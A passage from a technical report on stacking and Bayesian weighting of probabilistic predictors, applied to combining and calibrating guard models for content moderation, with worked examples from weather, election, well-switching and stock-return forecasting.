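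Stacking reacts much less than BMA to an accidental imbalance in the labelled set. With 106 explicit and 94 coded items, it gives A a weight of 0.56, B 0.44 and C zero. Under BMA without C, the ratio of A's weight to B's was 530,000 to 1, and even pseudo-BMA+ gave A 0.80. The stacked pool scores −0.513 on the balanced stream, close to the best possible −0.511. A posterior distribution over the weights would show how uncertain they are with a labelled set of this size.

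### Copies and near-copies

If the operator adds an exact copy of A, the best pool still consists half of A's probabilities and half of B's. Any division of A's half between A and its copy gives the same pool, so infinitely many sets of weights achieve the best score.

The weights the algorithm returns then depend on where it starts. The two copies have the same ratio at every step, so their weights stay in the proportion they started in. Equal starting weights lead to 0.25 for each copy, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. If one copy starts with four times the weight of the other, the copies end at 0.4 and 0.1. Someone reading the equal-start result might conclude that B deserves twice as much trust as A, although the two are equally good.

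Near-identical models usually have a single best set of weights, but those weights can look just as odd. The Stan guide compares three models of the island tool counts. The first uses population and contact with other islands, the second adds an interaction between the two, and the third uses population alone. The interaction is close to zero, so the first two models predict almost the same counts.

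| Model | Plain pseudo-BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Population and contact | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Population, contact and interaction | 0.19 | 0 |
| Population alone | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Pseudo-BMA ranks the models by their individual scores, which puts the population-only model last. Stacking gives that model a weight of 0.20 because its predictions differ from those of the best model. The interaction model predicts better on its own than the population-only model but adds nothing to the combination. With only ten data points, the 0.20 is a rough estimate.

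An operator with several guard models built on one base model could see the same pattern. Interpreting the total weight of all models that share a base is safer than interpreting each model's weight separately, because the total is much less arbitrary than how it is divided among them.

### How well stacking predicts

In their main simulation, Yao and colleagues followed a design by Breiman. They generated an outcome from 15 variables that each had a weak effect but together accounted for four fifths of its variance. In the M-open version, each of the 15 candidate models used a single variable, so none was correct. They tried samples of 5 to 200 observations, repeated each experiment 100 times, and measured the log score on 200 new observations.

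In a comparison with six other methods, including stacking of means, Bayesian model averaging (BMA), and picking the single best model, stacking of distributions seemed to do best even in small samples, and it kept its lead in large ones. BMA beat picking a single model in small samples, but this advantage vanished as the sample grew and BMA converged on one model.

In the M-closed version, with its 15 nested models, stacking was unstable in very small samples. One reason is that a leave-one-out score based on few observations varies greatly by chance. The other is that the approximation becomes poor, which Yao and colleagues saw with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Frozen detectors avoid only the second problem. Yao and colleagues left the small-sample problem to future research, though they suggest that a stronger prior on the weights could help when there are many models.

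Correlated candidates did not hurt the predictions. In a further simulation, three models each used one of three variables, with correlations between the variables ranging from −0.3 to 0.9. At every correlation and sample size, stacking beat a full mixture model, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. The mixture model also took about 30 times as long to run.

One of their real examples has yes/no outcomes, as moderation does. The models predict whether each of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic switched to another well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model with curves for distance and arsenic level, and 0.09 to a plain logistic regression. Although the flexible model contains the plain one as a special case, the plain one still helped by partly smoothing out an implausible dip in the flexible model at very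 short distances.

Theory supports these findings for large samples. Zulj and colleagues show that, for stacked linear and logistic regressions, the loss under the estimated weights approaches the loss under the best possible weights, so no single candidate can do better in the limit. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result for the narrower case of nested linear regressions, each with at least three more dimensions than the last, stacked using a penalty in place of cross-validation. The stack has a strictly lower expected error than the single model that a standard selection criterion would pick, with the largest gains in noisy data. Part of that gain comes from shrinking estimates that had overfitted, so it does not carry over directly to frozen detectors. The case for stacking frozen detectors is simpler, because the operator estimates only K − 1 free weights and, with enough independent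 items, the score on the labelled set approaches the expected score on similar content.

### What a linear pool cannot do

The best linear pool can still be a poor way to combine yes/no predictions. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest predictions, so if every detector gives an item 0.9, the pool also gives it 0.9 whatever the weights, which may be too cautious. Suppose harmful and harmless items are equally common, and each of two detectors gives a probability of 0.9 to 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Each detector is then calibrated. If they are also conditionally independent given the label, an item that both score 0.9 has odds of 81 to 1 of being harmful, or a probability of 0.988.

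The equal pool of these two detectors is *underconfident*, meaning that its probabilities are too close to one half. Of the items it scores 0.9, 98.8% are harmful. When the detectors disagree, it gives 0.5, which is correct. Its expected calibration error is 7.2%, although each detector's is zero. Changing the weights would not help, because items on which both detectors give 0.9 would still get 0.9.

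This is a general problem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two have positive weight. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for a class of scoring rules that includes squared error, a pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident by twice the forecasts' average disagreement. In the example, the pool's stated probabilities imply a mean squared error of 0.119, but the actual error is 0.061. The gap of 0.058 is twice the average disagreement of 0.029. Disagreement also improves the pool's accuracy, so the pools that gain most from mixing are the most underconfident.

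*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites 2004 work by Hora in which linear pooling gave better-calibrated forecasts than the members because the members were overconfident. The underconfidence that pooling introduces then offsets the members' overconfidence, though not necessarily in full.

### Alternatives to the linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the *beta-transformed linear pool*, which passes the linear pool's output through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both parameters are 1, the output doesn't change. If both are 2, a pooled 0.9 becomes 0.972, and if both are 3, it becomes 0.991, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. The operator estimates α and β from the labelled set along with the weights. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out that the same transformation can recalibrate a single forecast. According to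 *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), the beta-transformed pool is less widely used than the linear pool.

A *log-linear pool* averages on the scale of log odds. The log odds, or logit, of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and the pool is

logit(p) = w₁ logit(p₁) + … + w_K logit(p_K)

with weights that are not negative and add up to one. This is still an average, so two detectors at 0.9 still give 0.9. But it gives more influence to confident detectors. In the running example, an equal log-linear pool of A and B gives every true label 0.663 instead of 0.6, and the log score rises from −0.511 to −0.412. C still gets a weight of zero.

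*Logistic stacking* drops the restrictions on the weights and adds an intercept b₀:

logit(p) = b₀ + b₁ logit(p₁) + … + b_K logit(p_K)

The operator fits this as a logistic regression, with the labels as outcomes and the detectors' logits as inputs. If the intercept b₀ is 0 and both coefficients are 1, two detectors that each output 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.988, which is correct if the detectors are conditionally independent. If the detectors largely repeat each other, the fitted coefficients will be smaller. The intercept can correct a detector that flags too much or too little.

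This freedom has drawbacks. A coefficient can be negative, so that a higher score from one detector lowers the combined probability. The coefficients are not shares of a total, so they are even harder to interpret as measures of trust than stacking weights. They can also grow without limit. In the running example, the sum of A's and B's logits has the correct sign for every item, so larger coefficients always improve the score and the regression has no finite solution. A prior or penalty fixes this, but its strength then largely determines the solution.

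The table compares the rules in three situations. In the last column, one detector is confidently wrong and gives the true label a probability of 0.001, while another gives it 0.9.

| Rule for two detectors | A and B, any item | Both at 0.9 | One at 0.001, one at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.451 |
| Beta-transformed pool, α = β = 2 | 0.648 | 0.972 | 0.426 |
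| Log-linear pool, equal weights | 0.663 | 0.900 | 0.087 |
| Logistic stacking, b₀ = 0, both coefficients 1 | 0.794 | 0.988 | 0.009 |

Rules that average log odds do better when the detectors' confidence is informative and much worse when a detector is confidently wrong. If any detector with positive weight gives the true label a probability of exactly zero, a log-linear pool does too, while a linear pool can still give it a positive probability. The choice of rule for moderation therefore depends heavily on how often guard models are confidently wrong. More complex rules also don't always do better in practice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) proposes a more complex method but quotes an earlier finding that simple averages seem to do at least as well for yes/no events.

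### How well calibrated guard models are

Most guard models are overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. On prompts written to evade safeguards, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. The researchers left out commercial moderation services because their scores are not simply probabilities. An operator should convert such scores to probabilities before pooling them.

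Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report similar errors for 13 guard models on seven datasets in *Safety Reconstructed*, which introduces one of the 13, LLaDA-Guard. Six of them appear below:

| Guard model | Average calibration error | Range across datasets | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% | −0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% | −0.47 |
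| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% | −0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% to 27.1% | −1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% | −0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% to 65.4% | −0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 has the median calibration error of the 13 detectors but by far the worst log score, −1.69. Giving every item a probability of 0.5 would score better, at −0.69. Llama Guard 4 classifies most items correctly, so its low score probably comes from a minority of items it gets wrong with extreme confidence, which the log score penalizes heavily. BMA would give such a detector almost no weight. Stacking could still use it, because averaging with the other detectors makes the combined probabilities less extreme on the items it gets badly wrong.

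The ranges matter as much as the averages. Granite Guardian 2B had an error of 3.3% on one set of model responses and 65.4% on harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. A correction learned on one kind of content may therefore fail on another.

The usual correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides a detector's logit by a constant T. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards one half without changing any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found them all overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at T = 2.7 and 0.62 at T = 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Before scaling, four dedicated guards had a lower average calibration error than the general-purpose models, about 0.13 against 0.205, on benchmarks with no documented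 overlap with their training data.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a bias towards one verdict. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and it would flag the same items after scaling. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. Logistic stacking could correct part of this bias through its intercept.

Temperature scaling also needs scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons in text before its verdict. For the label-only guard, a single temperature reduced the calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Those scores have infinite logits, which stay infinite when divided by any constant, so the operator should treat such a detector's output as only a label.

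Changes in training can also reduce calibration error. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training Llama Guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases cut the models' calibration error by 35% to 40%. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that, on input formats new to UniGuard, its small guard had an average calibration error 35 percentage points lower than that of Qwen3Guard's smallest version.

Calibration on unfamiliar content is still difficult, even for models built to estimate reliability. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right and tested them on 13 datasets not used in training. The best pairing still had a calibration error of 20.6%, although the predictions usually ranked right verdicts above wrong ones. An operator should therefore fit temperatures and stacking weights on recent items from its own platform, and refit them when the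 content changes.

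## Posterior distributions over stacking weights

Stacking weights alone do not show how strongly the labels support them. If 200 labels give classifier A a weight of 0.56, the operator cannot tell from the weight alone whether 0.4 would have done almost as well. One remedy is to infer a probability distribution over the possible weights. Researchers call this distribution a posterior over weights, but they also use "posterior weight" for two other quantities.

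### Three meanings of "posterior weight"

In BMA, a posterior weight is the probability that a model is true. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) discusses a recent example, Large Language Bayes, which samples many candidate statistical models from a written description of a problem. The method weights each candidate by its marginal likelihood, so it makes the same assumption as BMA, that one of the candidates is adequate.

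Bayesian stacking treats each detector's weight as an unknown mixing proportion with a posterior distribution. This posterior might put detector C's share of the best pool at 0.1, give or take 0.1. More labels narrow the distribution around the best pool's weights, whereas they push BMA towards a single detector.

Other methods infer a separate weight for each post, which sets how much to rely on detector A for that post. Each weight therefore describes the detector only for that post.

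All three weights can differ for the same detector. In the running example with 200 evenly split items, C's BMA weight is almost 1. Its mixing weight has a posterior mean of about 0.15 under a flat prior. Its best weight on any single item is zero, because on every item either A or B gives the true label a higher probability than C does.

### Turning the stacking score into a likelihood

Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, extend the group's earlier work by treating the stacking objective as a log likelihood with the weights as its parameters. If p_ik is again detector k's probability on the true label of item i, then

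log p(w | y) = Σ_i log(w₁p_i1 + … + w_K p_iK) + log p(w) + constant

The sum is n times the stacking score, and p(w) is the prior on the weights. With a flat prior, the most probable weights are the ordinary stacking weights, so the Bayesian version adds only the distribution around them.

As in ordinary stacking, the models must not have been fitted to the labels in the sum, or the analysis uses the data twice. To justify using leave-one-out predictions in a likelihood, Yao and colleagues imagine a second dataset of the same size from the same source. The analyst would fit the models to that dataset and use the real one only to estimate the weights. They average over what the second dataset might have contained, and leave-one-out predictions approximate that average. Frozen detectors come close to this setup because each vendor has trained its detector on other data.

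Converting the stacking objective into a posterior over the weights depends on the log score, because the exponential of a summed log score is the probability of the labels under the pool. The exponential of a squared error has no such meaning without further assumptions. Multiplying the squared error by ten, for example, would make the "posterior" much narrower without any new data.

### A wide posterior around a clear best pool

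Suppose the operator has 100 explicit and 100 coded items. The best pool is half A and half B, and it gives every true label a probability of 0.6. Moving a total weight of c equally from A and B to C lowers that probability to 0.6 − 0.02c. For c = 0.3, the probability is 0.594, and the log likelihood changes by 200 × log(0.594/0.6), or −2.01.

| Weight of C | Probability on the true label | Change in log likelihood, 200 items | Change in log likelihood, 2,000 items |
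|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | −0.7 | −6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | −2.0 | −20.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.590 | −3.4 | −33.6 |
| 1 | 0.580 | −6.8 | −67.8 |

A loss of 2 units means the labels are about 7.5 times as probable under the best pool as under the alternative, which is modest evidence. Under BMA, the same 200 labels made C about 3 billion times as probable as A. The labels also only loosely determine the split between A and B. With C at zero, any weight for A between 0.36 and 0.64 loses less than 2 units.

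With a flat prior over the weights, C's posterior weight has a median of about 0.10 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.43. A's weight has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.25 and 0.57. The predictions change little across these ranges. A pool that uses the posterior means scores −0.516, against −0.511 for the best pool. An operator can therefore be confident in the pool while knowing little about each detector's weight. A stacking weight of zero for C is also weak evidence that C should be left out of the pool.

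These widths are useful even though nobody believes that a pool generated the labels. With only A and B, the posterior standard deviation of A's weight is about 0.07. If the operator drew many random sets of 200 items, the best weight for A would also vary across sets with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The two agree because the pool's probability is linear in the weights. This makes the curvature of the log likelihood at its peak match the sampling variability of its slope, whether or not the pool is the true model, as long as none of the best weights is zero.

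The agreement holds only if the items are independent. If the 200 items were 50 posts, each in four near-identical versions, the posterior would be about half as wide as it should be.

### What a prior on the weights does

A prior matters most when there are few labels or when many sets of weights predict almost equally well. Yao and colleagues mention one option, a Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution over proportions) with a parameter above 1. Its density falls to zero wherever any weight is zero. In the running example, setting the parameter to 2 for each detector moves C's most probable weight from 0 to 0.11. Such a prior also makes the best set of weights unique. For example, ordinary stacking can divide weight between two exact copies of A in infinitely many ways, but this prior makes the best division an equal one.

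Even a flat prior favours detectors that have copies. With A, B and C, it gives each detector an average weight of one third before any labels arrive. Adding a copy of A raises the combined average weight of A and its copy to one half. Labels gradually correct this, but with a small labelled set the operator may need to divide one share of the prior among related detectors, as under BMA.

Vassend found that stacking could struggle on small datasets even when a prior regularised the weights by pulling them towards a default. Vassend's alternative also starts from default weights, but lowers them for models that predict their own training data much better than new data. Starting from equal weights instead gave much worse predictions. Frozen detectors have not been fitted to the labelled set, so they have no such overfitting to correct, and the alternative's advantage may not carry over to them.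 Vassend interprets the weights as comparative trust in each model's predictive accuracy rather than as degrees of belief that a model is true.

### Weights that vary by group

One set of weights cannot suit every kind of content if detectors have different strengths. An operator could estimate separate weights for each language or harm category, but a language with 20 labelled items would get very unreliable weights. Yao and colleagues propose *hierarchical stacking*, which gives each group its own weights but also uses data from the other groups to estimate them when a group has few labels.

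The method first replaces the weights with numbers that can take any value. For detector k in group j,

w_jk = exp(α_jk) / [exp(α_j1) + … + exp(α_jK)]

with α_jK fixed at zero. This is the softmax function. Each α_jk is the logarithm of detector k's weight divided by the weight of the last detector, which serves as a reference. Values of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The prior then ties the groups together:

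α_jk ~ Normal(μ_k, σ_k)

Here μ_k is detector k's average across groups, and σ_k is how much the groups vary around that average. The method infers both along with the weights, so the labels help determine how much information the groups share.

Two limiting cases show what σ_k does. As it approaches zero, every group gets the same weights, which is ordinary stacking, or *complete pooling*. As it grows without limit, the prior has no effect and each group gets its own best weights, or *no pooling*. Between these limits, a group's estimate is roughly

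α_jk ≈ (a_jk/s_jk² + μ_k/σ_k²) / (1/s_jk² + 1/σ_k²)

where a_jk is the estimate from that group alone and s_jk is its standard error. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so small groups move furthest towards the mean.

For example, suppose only A and B are available and 65% of the items in each of two languages are explicit. The best weight for A in each language is then 0.8. If μ corresponds to equal weights and σ is 0.5, a language with 1,000 labelled items gets a weight of about 0.77 for A, while one with 40 gets about 0.58. The second weight stays closer to the average of 0.5 because 40 items are too few to justify a larger shift.

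An operator may want the weights to depend on several features. With five detectors, ten harm categories and eight languages, separate weights for every combination would require 320 free parameters. An additive model makes each α the sum of an average, a category effect and a language effect, which requires only 76. Yao and colleagues report that additive models without interactions are often adequate. They usually give σ_k a half-normal prior with scale 1, which discourages very large differences between groups. In their experience, doubling that scale rarely matters, but changing the structure of the prior can.

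Group weights also work when the mix of content changes. If the share of coded items in the running example rose from 50% to 80%, the best fixed weights would move from half A and half B to all B. An operator who could recognise the wording would already be using A for explicit items and B for coded ones, and would not need to adjust the weights. This assumes that each detector stays as reliable as before on each kind of wording, so group weights offer no protection when users invent new code words.

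### Why the method samples

Ordinary stacking chooses the weights that maximize its objective. In the hierarchical model, the maximum is useless because when every group has exactly the average weights, the prior density grows without limit as σ_k approaches 0. With ten groups, reducing σ_k from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the density by 10 billion. A search for the maximum would therefore end at complete pooling regardless of the labels.

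The peak is so narrow, however, that it contains little of the total probability. Yao and colleagues therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw many sets of values in proportion to their posterior probability, and average the resulting weights. For a linear pool, though not a log-linear one, predicting with these average weights is the same as averaging the predictions from every draw, because the pool is linear in the weights. The individual draws still show how uncertain each weight is, and they can be used to estimate the stacked model's accuracy on new data without refitting everything.

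*Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking* (Wakayama and Sugasawa, 2024) avoids sampling by finding a single best set of weights that vary with the covariates. It uses an expectation-maximisation algorithm to minimise squared error plus a penalty on how much the weights vary. The method beat conventional model averaging in simulations and in predicting land prices. But its weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so for yes/no labels the combined prediction could fall below zero or above one.

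### How hierarchical stacking has performed

Yao and colleagues' most detailed test uses polls from the 2016 US presidential election. The eight candidate models were one based on political and economic fundamentals, one that tracks opinion through polls, and six variants of the polling model. Each week, they used the candidates' forecasts over the previous four weeks to estimate weights for each state, then predicted the following week's polls rather than the election result.

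Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score, followed by one shared set of weights, separate weights for each state, and picking a single model. Its lead was largest early in the year, when polls were scarce, and shrank as the candidate models' forecasts became more alike. In states with few polls it did about as well as shared weights, and in states with more polls it did better. Separate weights did worst in states with few, moderate and many polls alike, although they performed well in Florida and North Carolina close to election day. This suggests that an operator can let weights vary by language with little loss in predictive performance for languages with few labels, if the prior ties the languages together.

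Yao and colleagues also returned to the survey of Bangladeshi households with unsafe wells, this time stacking five logistic regressions with weights that depended on arsenic level, distance to a safe well, education and community membership. Over 50 random splits into 2,000 training and 1,020 test households, hierarchical stacking had the best log score and the lowest calibration error.

Without the prior, nearly all the weights went to zero or one. That version still had a better log score than picking a single model, but it had the highest calibration error of the four methods. It also inferred a large effect on the weights from only the 7% of respondents who had at least a high school education, whereas the hierarchical version did not.

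*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (Lamirel, Moya and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to astronomy. It combines three models of stars, using weights that vary with properties such as temperature and luminosity, and averages their predictions over the posterior of the weights. On a dataset of 488 stars, a fifth of them held out for testing, the average error was 3.5% for mass and 2.1% for radius. These errors were lower than those of standard formulas and machine-learning baselines, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from varying the weights.

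### ARHOCD and weights for single items

If each group contained only one item, every item would have its own weights. Stacking without a prior fails in this case because the best score comes from putting all the weight on whichever detector happened to give that item's label the highest probability, which gives no information about how to weight the next item. A method that sets weights item by item must therefore look for signs of reliability in the predictions themselves.

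*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* presents such a method, ARHOCD, for detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content in texts that users may have altered to avoid detection. A language model first rewords the text in several ways, keeping its meaning. Five detectors, BERT and four related language models, then score the original and every rewording. With five rewordings, this gives 30 probabilities, each with its own weight. ARHOCD adds up the weighted probabilities and compares the total with a threshold.

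The prior on the weights comes from disagreement. Let v_m be the variance of detector m's probabilities across the versions of the text, and v_n the variance across detectors for version n. Before normalisation, the weight for that detector and version has a log-normal prior, meaning that its logarithm has a normal distribution. The mean of that logarithm is

exp(−c₁v_n) + exp(−c₂v_m)

where the researchers choose the positive constants c₁ and c₂. A detector that gives 0.9 to three versions has a variance of zero. One that gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.107. If c₂ is 10, the steady detector's typical weight is about 1.9 times the other's. The formula can never make one typical weight more than about 7.4 times another, so the prior is much gentler than BMA.

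The justification is that a detector's average squared error equals its variance plus the squared error of its mean prediction. If the second part is the same for every detector, the one with the larger variance is less accurate. But a detector can also be consistently wrong. If the text above is harmless, the steady detector has an average squared error of 0.81 and the variable one 0.36, yet the prior favours the steady one. In the running example, A would give the true label 0.3 on every coded version and B would give it 0.9. Both have zero variance, so the prior would treat them equally.

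The researchers tested the assumption on their own five detectors and found no significant differences in average predictions. That result is plausible for related models trained on the same data, but much less so for detectors with opposite blind spots.

A neural network then refines the weights. It applies attention, which relates the entries of a table to one another, to the table of probabilities and outputs the centre of each weight's distribution. The training objective favours high probabilities on the true labels and penalises departures from the prior, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The network processes new texts without their labels.

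This procedure, known as variational inference, approximates the posterior of each weight. The researchers fix the spread of the approximate posterior at that of the prior. Unlike the posterior over stacking weights, it therefore does not narrow as labels accumulate, and its width does not show how much the operator has learned.

They tested ARHOCD on 998 comments labelled for hate speech, 6,425 tweets labelled for rumours and 10,319 posts from an extremist forum. These are the accuracies on the rumour data, measured after alteration of the texts:

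| Version | Kinds of alteration used in training | New kind of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARHOCD | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Variance-based prior without learned refinement | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| Learned weights without the variance-based prior | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Most confident detector for each version | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| One fixed weight per detector | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Full weighting without the special training | 81.7% | 79.3% |
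| RoBERTa as the only detector | 78.9% | 69.2% |

The "special training" alternates between the detectors and the weight network, exposing each to altered texts and using separate data for each. The strongest competing method reached 82.1% on the new kind of alteration.

Most of the gain came from having several detectors and training them on altered texts. Setting weights item by item added only about one percentage point over fixed weights, or six or seven of the 643 test tweets, although the paper reports that the difference is statistically significant. The variance-based prior did slightly better than fixed weights even without learned refinement, so disagreement across rewordings carries some information about reliability.

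An operator who cannot retrain its detectors can still train the weight network alone. The researchers report that ARHOCD still compared well with its competitors in that setting, though fixing all the detectors made it less accurate than the full version. They also prove that adding detectors or rewordings raises a lower bound on the chance of a correct verdict. The proof sums the detectors' variances but omits their covariances, so it assumes that their predictions are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for five related models run on versions of the same text.

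### Guard models

No published study appears to have fitted Bayesian stacking with the log score to guard models and reported the posterior over their weights. The closest work scores each guard model separately. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard had almost identical F1 scores, 84.91 and 84.83, but LLaDA-Guard had the better log score, so BMA would favour it. Average scores are not enough to determine whether stacking would also give WildGuard some weight.

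The missing study would need few new tools. Yao and colleagues have published a short Stan program that samples the posterior of hierarchical stacking weights. Its main input is a table of the log probabilities that each model gave to the true labels, with a row for each item and a column for each model. Anyone who has run several guard models on the same labelled items and kept the probabilities can fill in this table.

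## Estimated weights in weather, epidemic and economic forecasting

Forecasters have fitted weights to real data for decades, often with far more outcomes than a moderation team has labels. Some good models received almost no weight, and in many cases equal weights did as well as fitted ones.

### A weather "BMA" that fits a mixture

Weather centres run a forecasting model several times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. They use the spread of the ensemble to gauge uncertainty, but the spread is usually too narrow. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) studied five runs of one regional model at the University of Washington. If the five forecasts and the observation all came from the same distribution, the observation would fall between the lowest and highest forecasts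 four times in six, or 66.7% of the time. For temperatures two days ahead in the Pacific Northwest in early 2000, the observation fell within that range only 29% of the time.

Their method first uses linear regression to correct each member's systematic error. It then puts a normal curve around each corrected forecast f_k, with the same standard deviation σ for every member. The final prediction is a weighted average of the five curves. The weights and σ maximise

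Σ log[w₁ g(y | f₁) + … + w₅ g(y | f₅)]

where g is the height of the normal curve at the observed temperature y, and the sum runs over all places and days in the previous 25 days of data. An expectation-maximisation algorithm finds the maximum.

Raftery and colleagues call this BMA and describe each weight as the posterior probability that a member is the best one. But the method maximises the log likelihood of a mixture, as stacking does, and the best member can differ between places and days. In one 25-day window, the two most accurate members had root-mean-square errors of 3.11 and 3.17 degrees, and their fitted weights were 0.38 and 0.27. Under ordinary BMA, 1,000 independent observations with that gap would produce odds of more than 100 million to 1 in favour of the more accurate member. Unlike stacking, however, the method fits the bias corrections and σ to the same days as the weights,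 with no data held out.

On later days, the method's 66.7% intervals contained 66.9% of observations, and its 90% intervals contained 90.0%. The 90% intervals were 66% narrower than intervals based only on the region's usual temperatures. Much of the gain in calibration came from σ. The spread of an ensemble reflects only the disagreement between its members, and σ adds the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew which member was best.

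Bias correction also improved the central forecast more than weighting did. The error was 3.15 degrees for the best raw member, 3.01 for the best corrected member and 2.94 for the weighted combination, so two thirds of the improvement came from correcting a single member. Jewson (2004) argued in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature* that flaws in the implementation would leave both the mean and the uncertainty less well calibrated than they could be. The coverage figures suggest that any such flaw in the uncertainty was small on average in this dataset.

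### Small weights for good but redundant members

The table shows the weights for that 25-day window. The last column, calculated here for comparison, gives weights that are inversely proportional to the squared error and ignore correlations.

| Member and source of its starting conditions | Error after bias correction | Fitted weight | Inverse-squared-error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVN, US weather service | 3.11 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
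| ETA, US weather service | 3.17 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| NGM, US weather service | 3.22 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| GEM, Canadian weather service | 3.36 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| NOGAPS, US Navy | 3.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

NGM was the third most accurate member but got the smallest weight. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with ETA's and 0.95 with AVN's, so it added little information to theirs. The Canadian member was less accurate but got eight times NGM's weight. It was also less similar to the others, with correlations of about 0.9. All the correlations are high partly because every member forecasts the same weather. Correlations between the members' errors would show more directly how much they duplicate one another.

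Dropping NGM only changed the error of the combined forecast from 2.94 to 2.93 degrees, and the intervals kept the same width and coverage. NGM left the ensemble in August 2000. Raftery and colleagues caution that a member of little use for one variable may still help with another, so they would want to check the weights for every variable before removing a member. Similarly, a detector that gets no weight for hate speech might be the only one that recognises requests for help with fraud.

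A member with a small weight can still be accurate on a particular day. For one June afternoon in Packwood, Washington, NGM's corrected forecast missed the temperature by 0.2 degrees, while AVN, which had the largest weight, was 7.4 degrees too cold.

### Too few days to fit the weights

Wilson, Raftery and two colleagues later applied the method to 16 members of a Canadian ensemble, using 25 to 80 days of data. On any given day most members got a weight of zero, and the members with nonzero weights kept changing. Hamill (2006), in *Comments on “Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System”*, suspected overfitting and tested for it with 14 runs of a single model. The errors of these runs should all have the same distribution, so the correct weights were equal.

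Hamill measured skill on a scale where 0 means no better than forecasting the usual climate and 1 means perfect. With 40 days of training data for one location near Montreal, the fitted weights scored 0.35 and equal weights scored 0.38. With 22 years of data, both scored 0.41. Hamill also found that, with the 40-day training set, each further step of the fitting algorithm improved the fit to those days but worsened the fit to new ones. An algorithm that starts from equal weights and stops early stays close to them, so early stopping acts like a crude prior in favour of equal weights.

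The 25-day window in the Washington study may have worked because each day supplied observations from many stations and there were only five weights to estimate. Each of Hamill's 40 days supplied only one observation, and there were 14 weights and a standard deviation to estimate. Whether a window is long enough therefore depends on the number of independent observations per weight, not the number of days. For small samples, Hamill suggests inverse-squared-error weights like those in the table, which stay close to equal when the members are similarly accurate.

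### Stock returns and optimal pools

Economists arrived at the same objective as stacking in a different way. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) combines six models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of US shares. The models differ mainly in how they describe volatility, the size of typical daily movements. Each model produced a full probability distribution for the return on each of 7,324 days from 1976 to 2005, using only earlier data. The log scores below are summed over all the days, not averaged.

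| Model | Score alone | Weight in the best pool | Points lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH (volatility depends on recent returns; large shocks are more common) | −9,317.5 | 0.417 | 15.5 |
| HMNM (switches between hidden states) | −9,336.6 | 0.264 | 31.3 |
| SV (volatility drifts randomly) | −9,460.9 | 0 | 0 |
| EGARCH (a variant of GARCH with normal shocks) | −9,549.4 | 0.319 | 19.5 |
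| GARCH (as t-GARCH, but with normal shocks) | −9,574.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian (constant volatility) | −10,570.8 | 0 | 0 |

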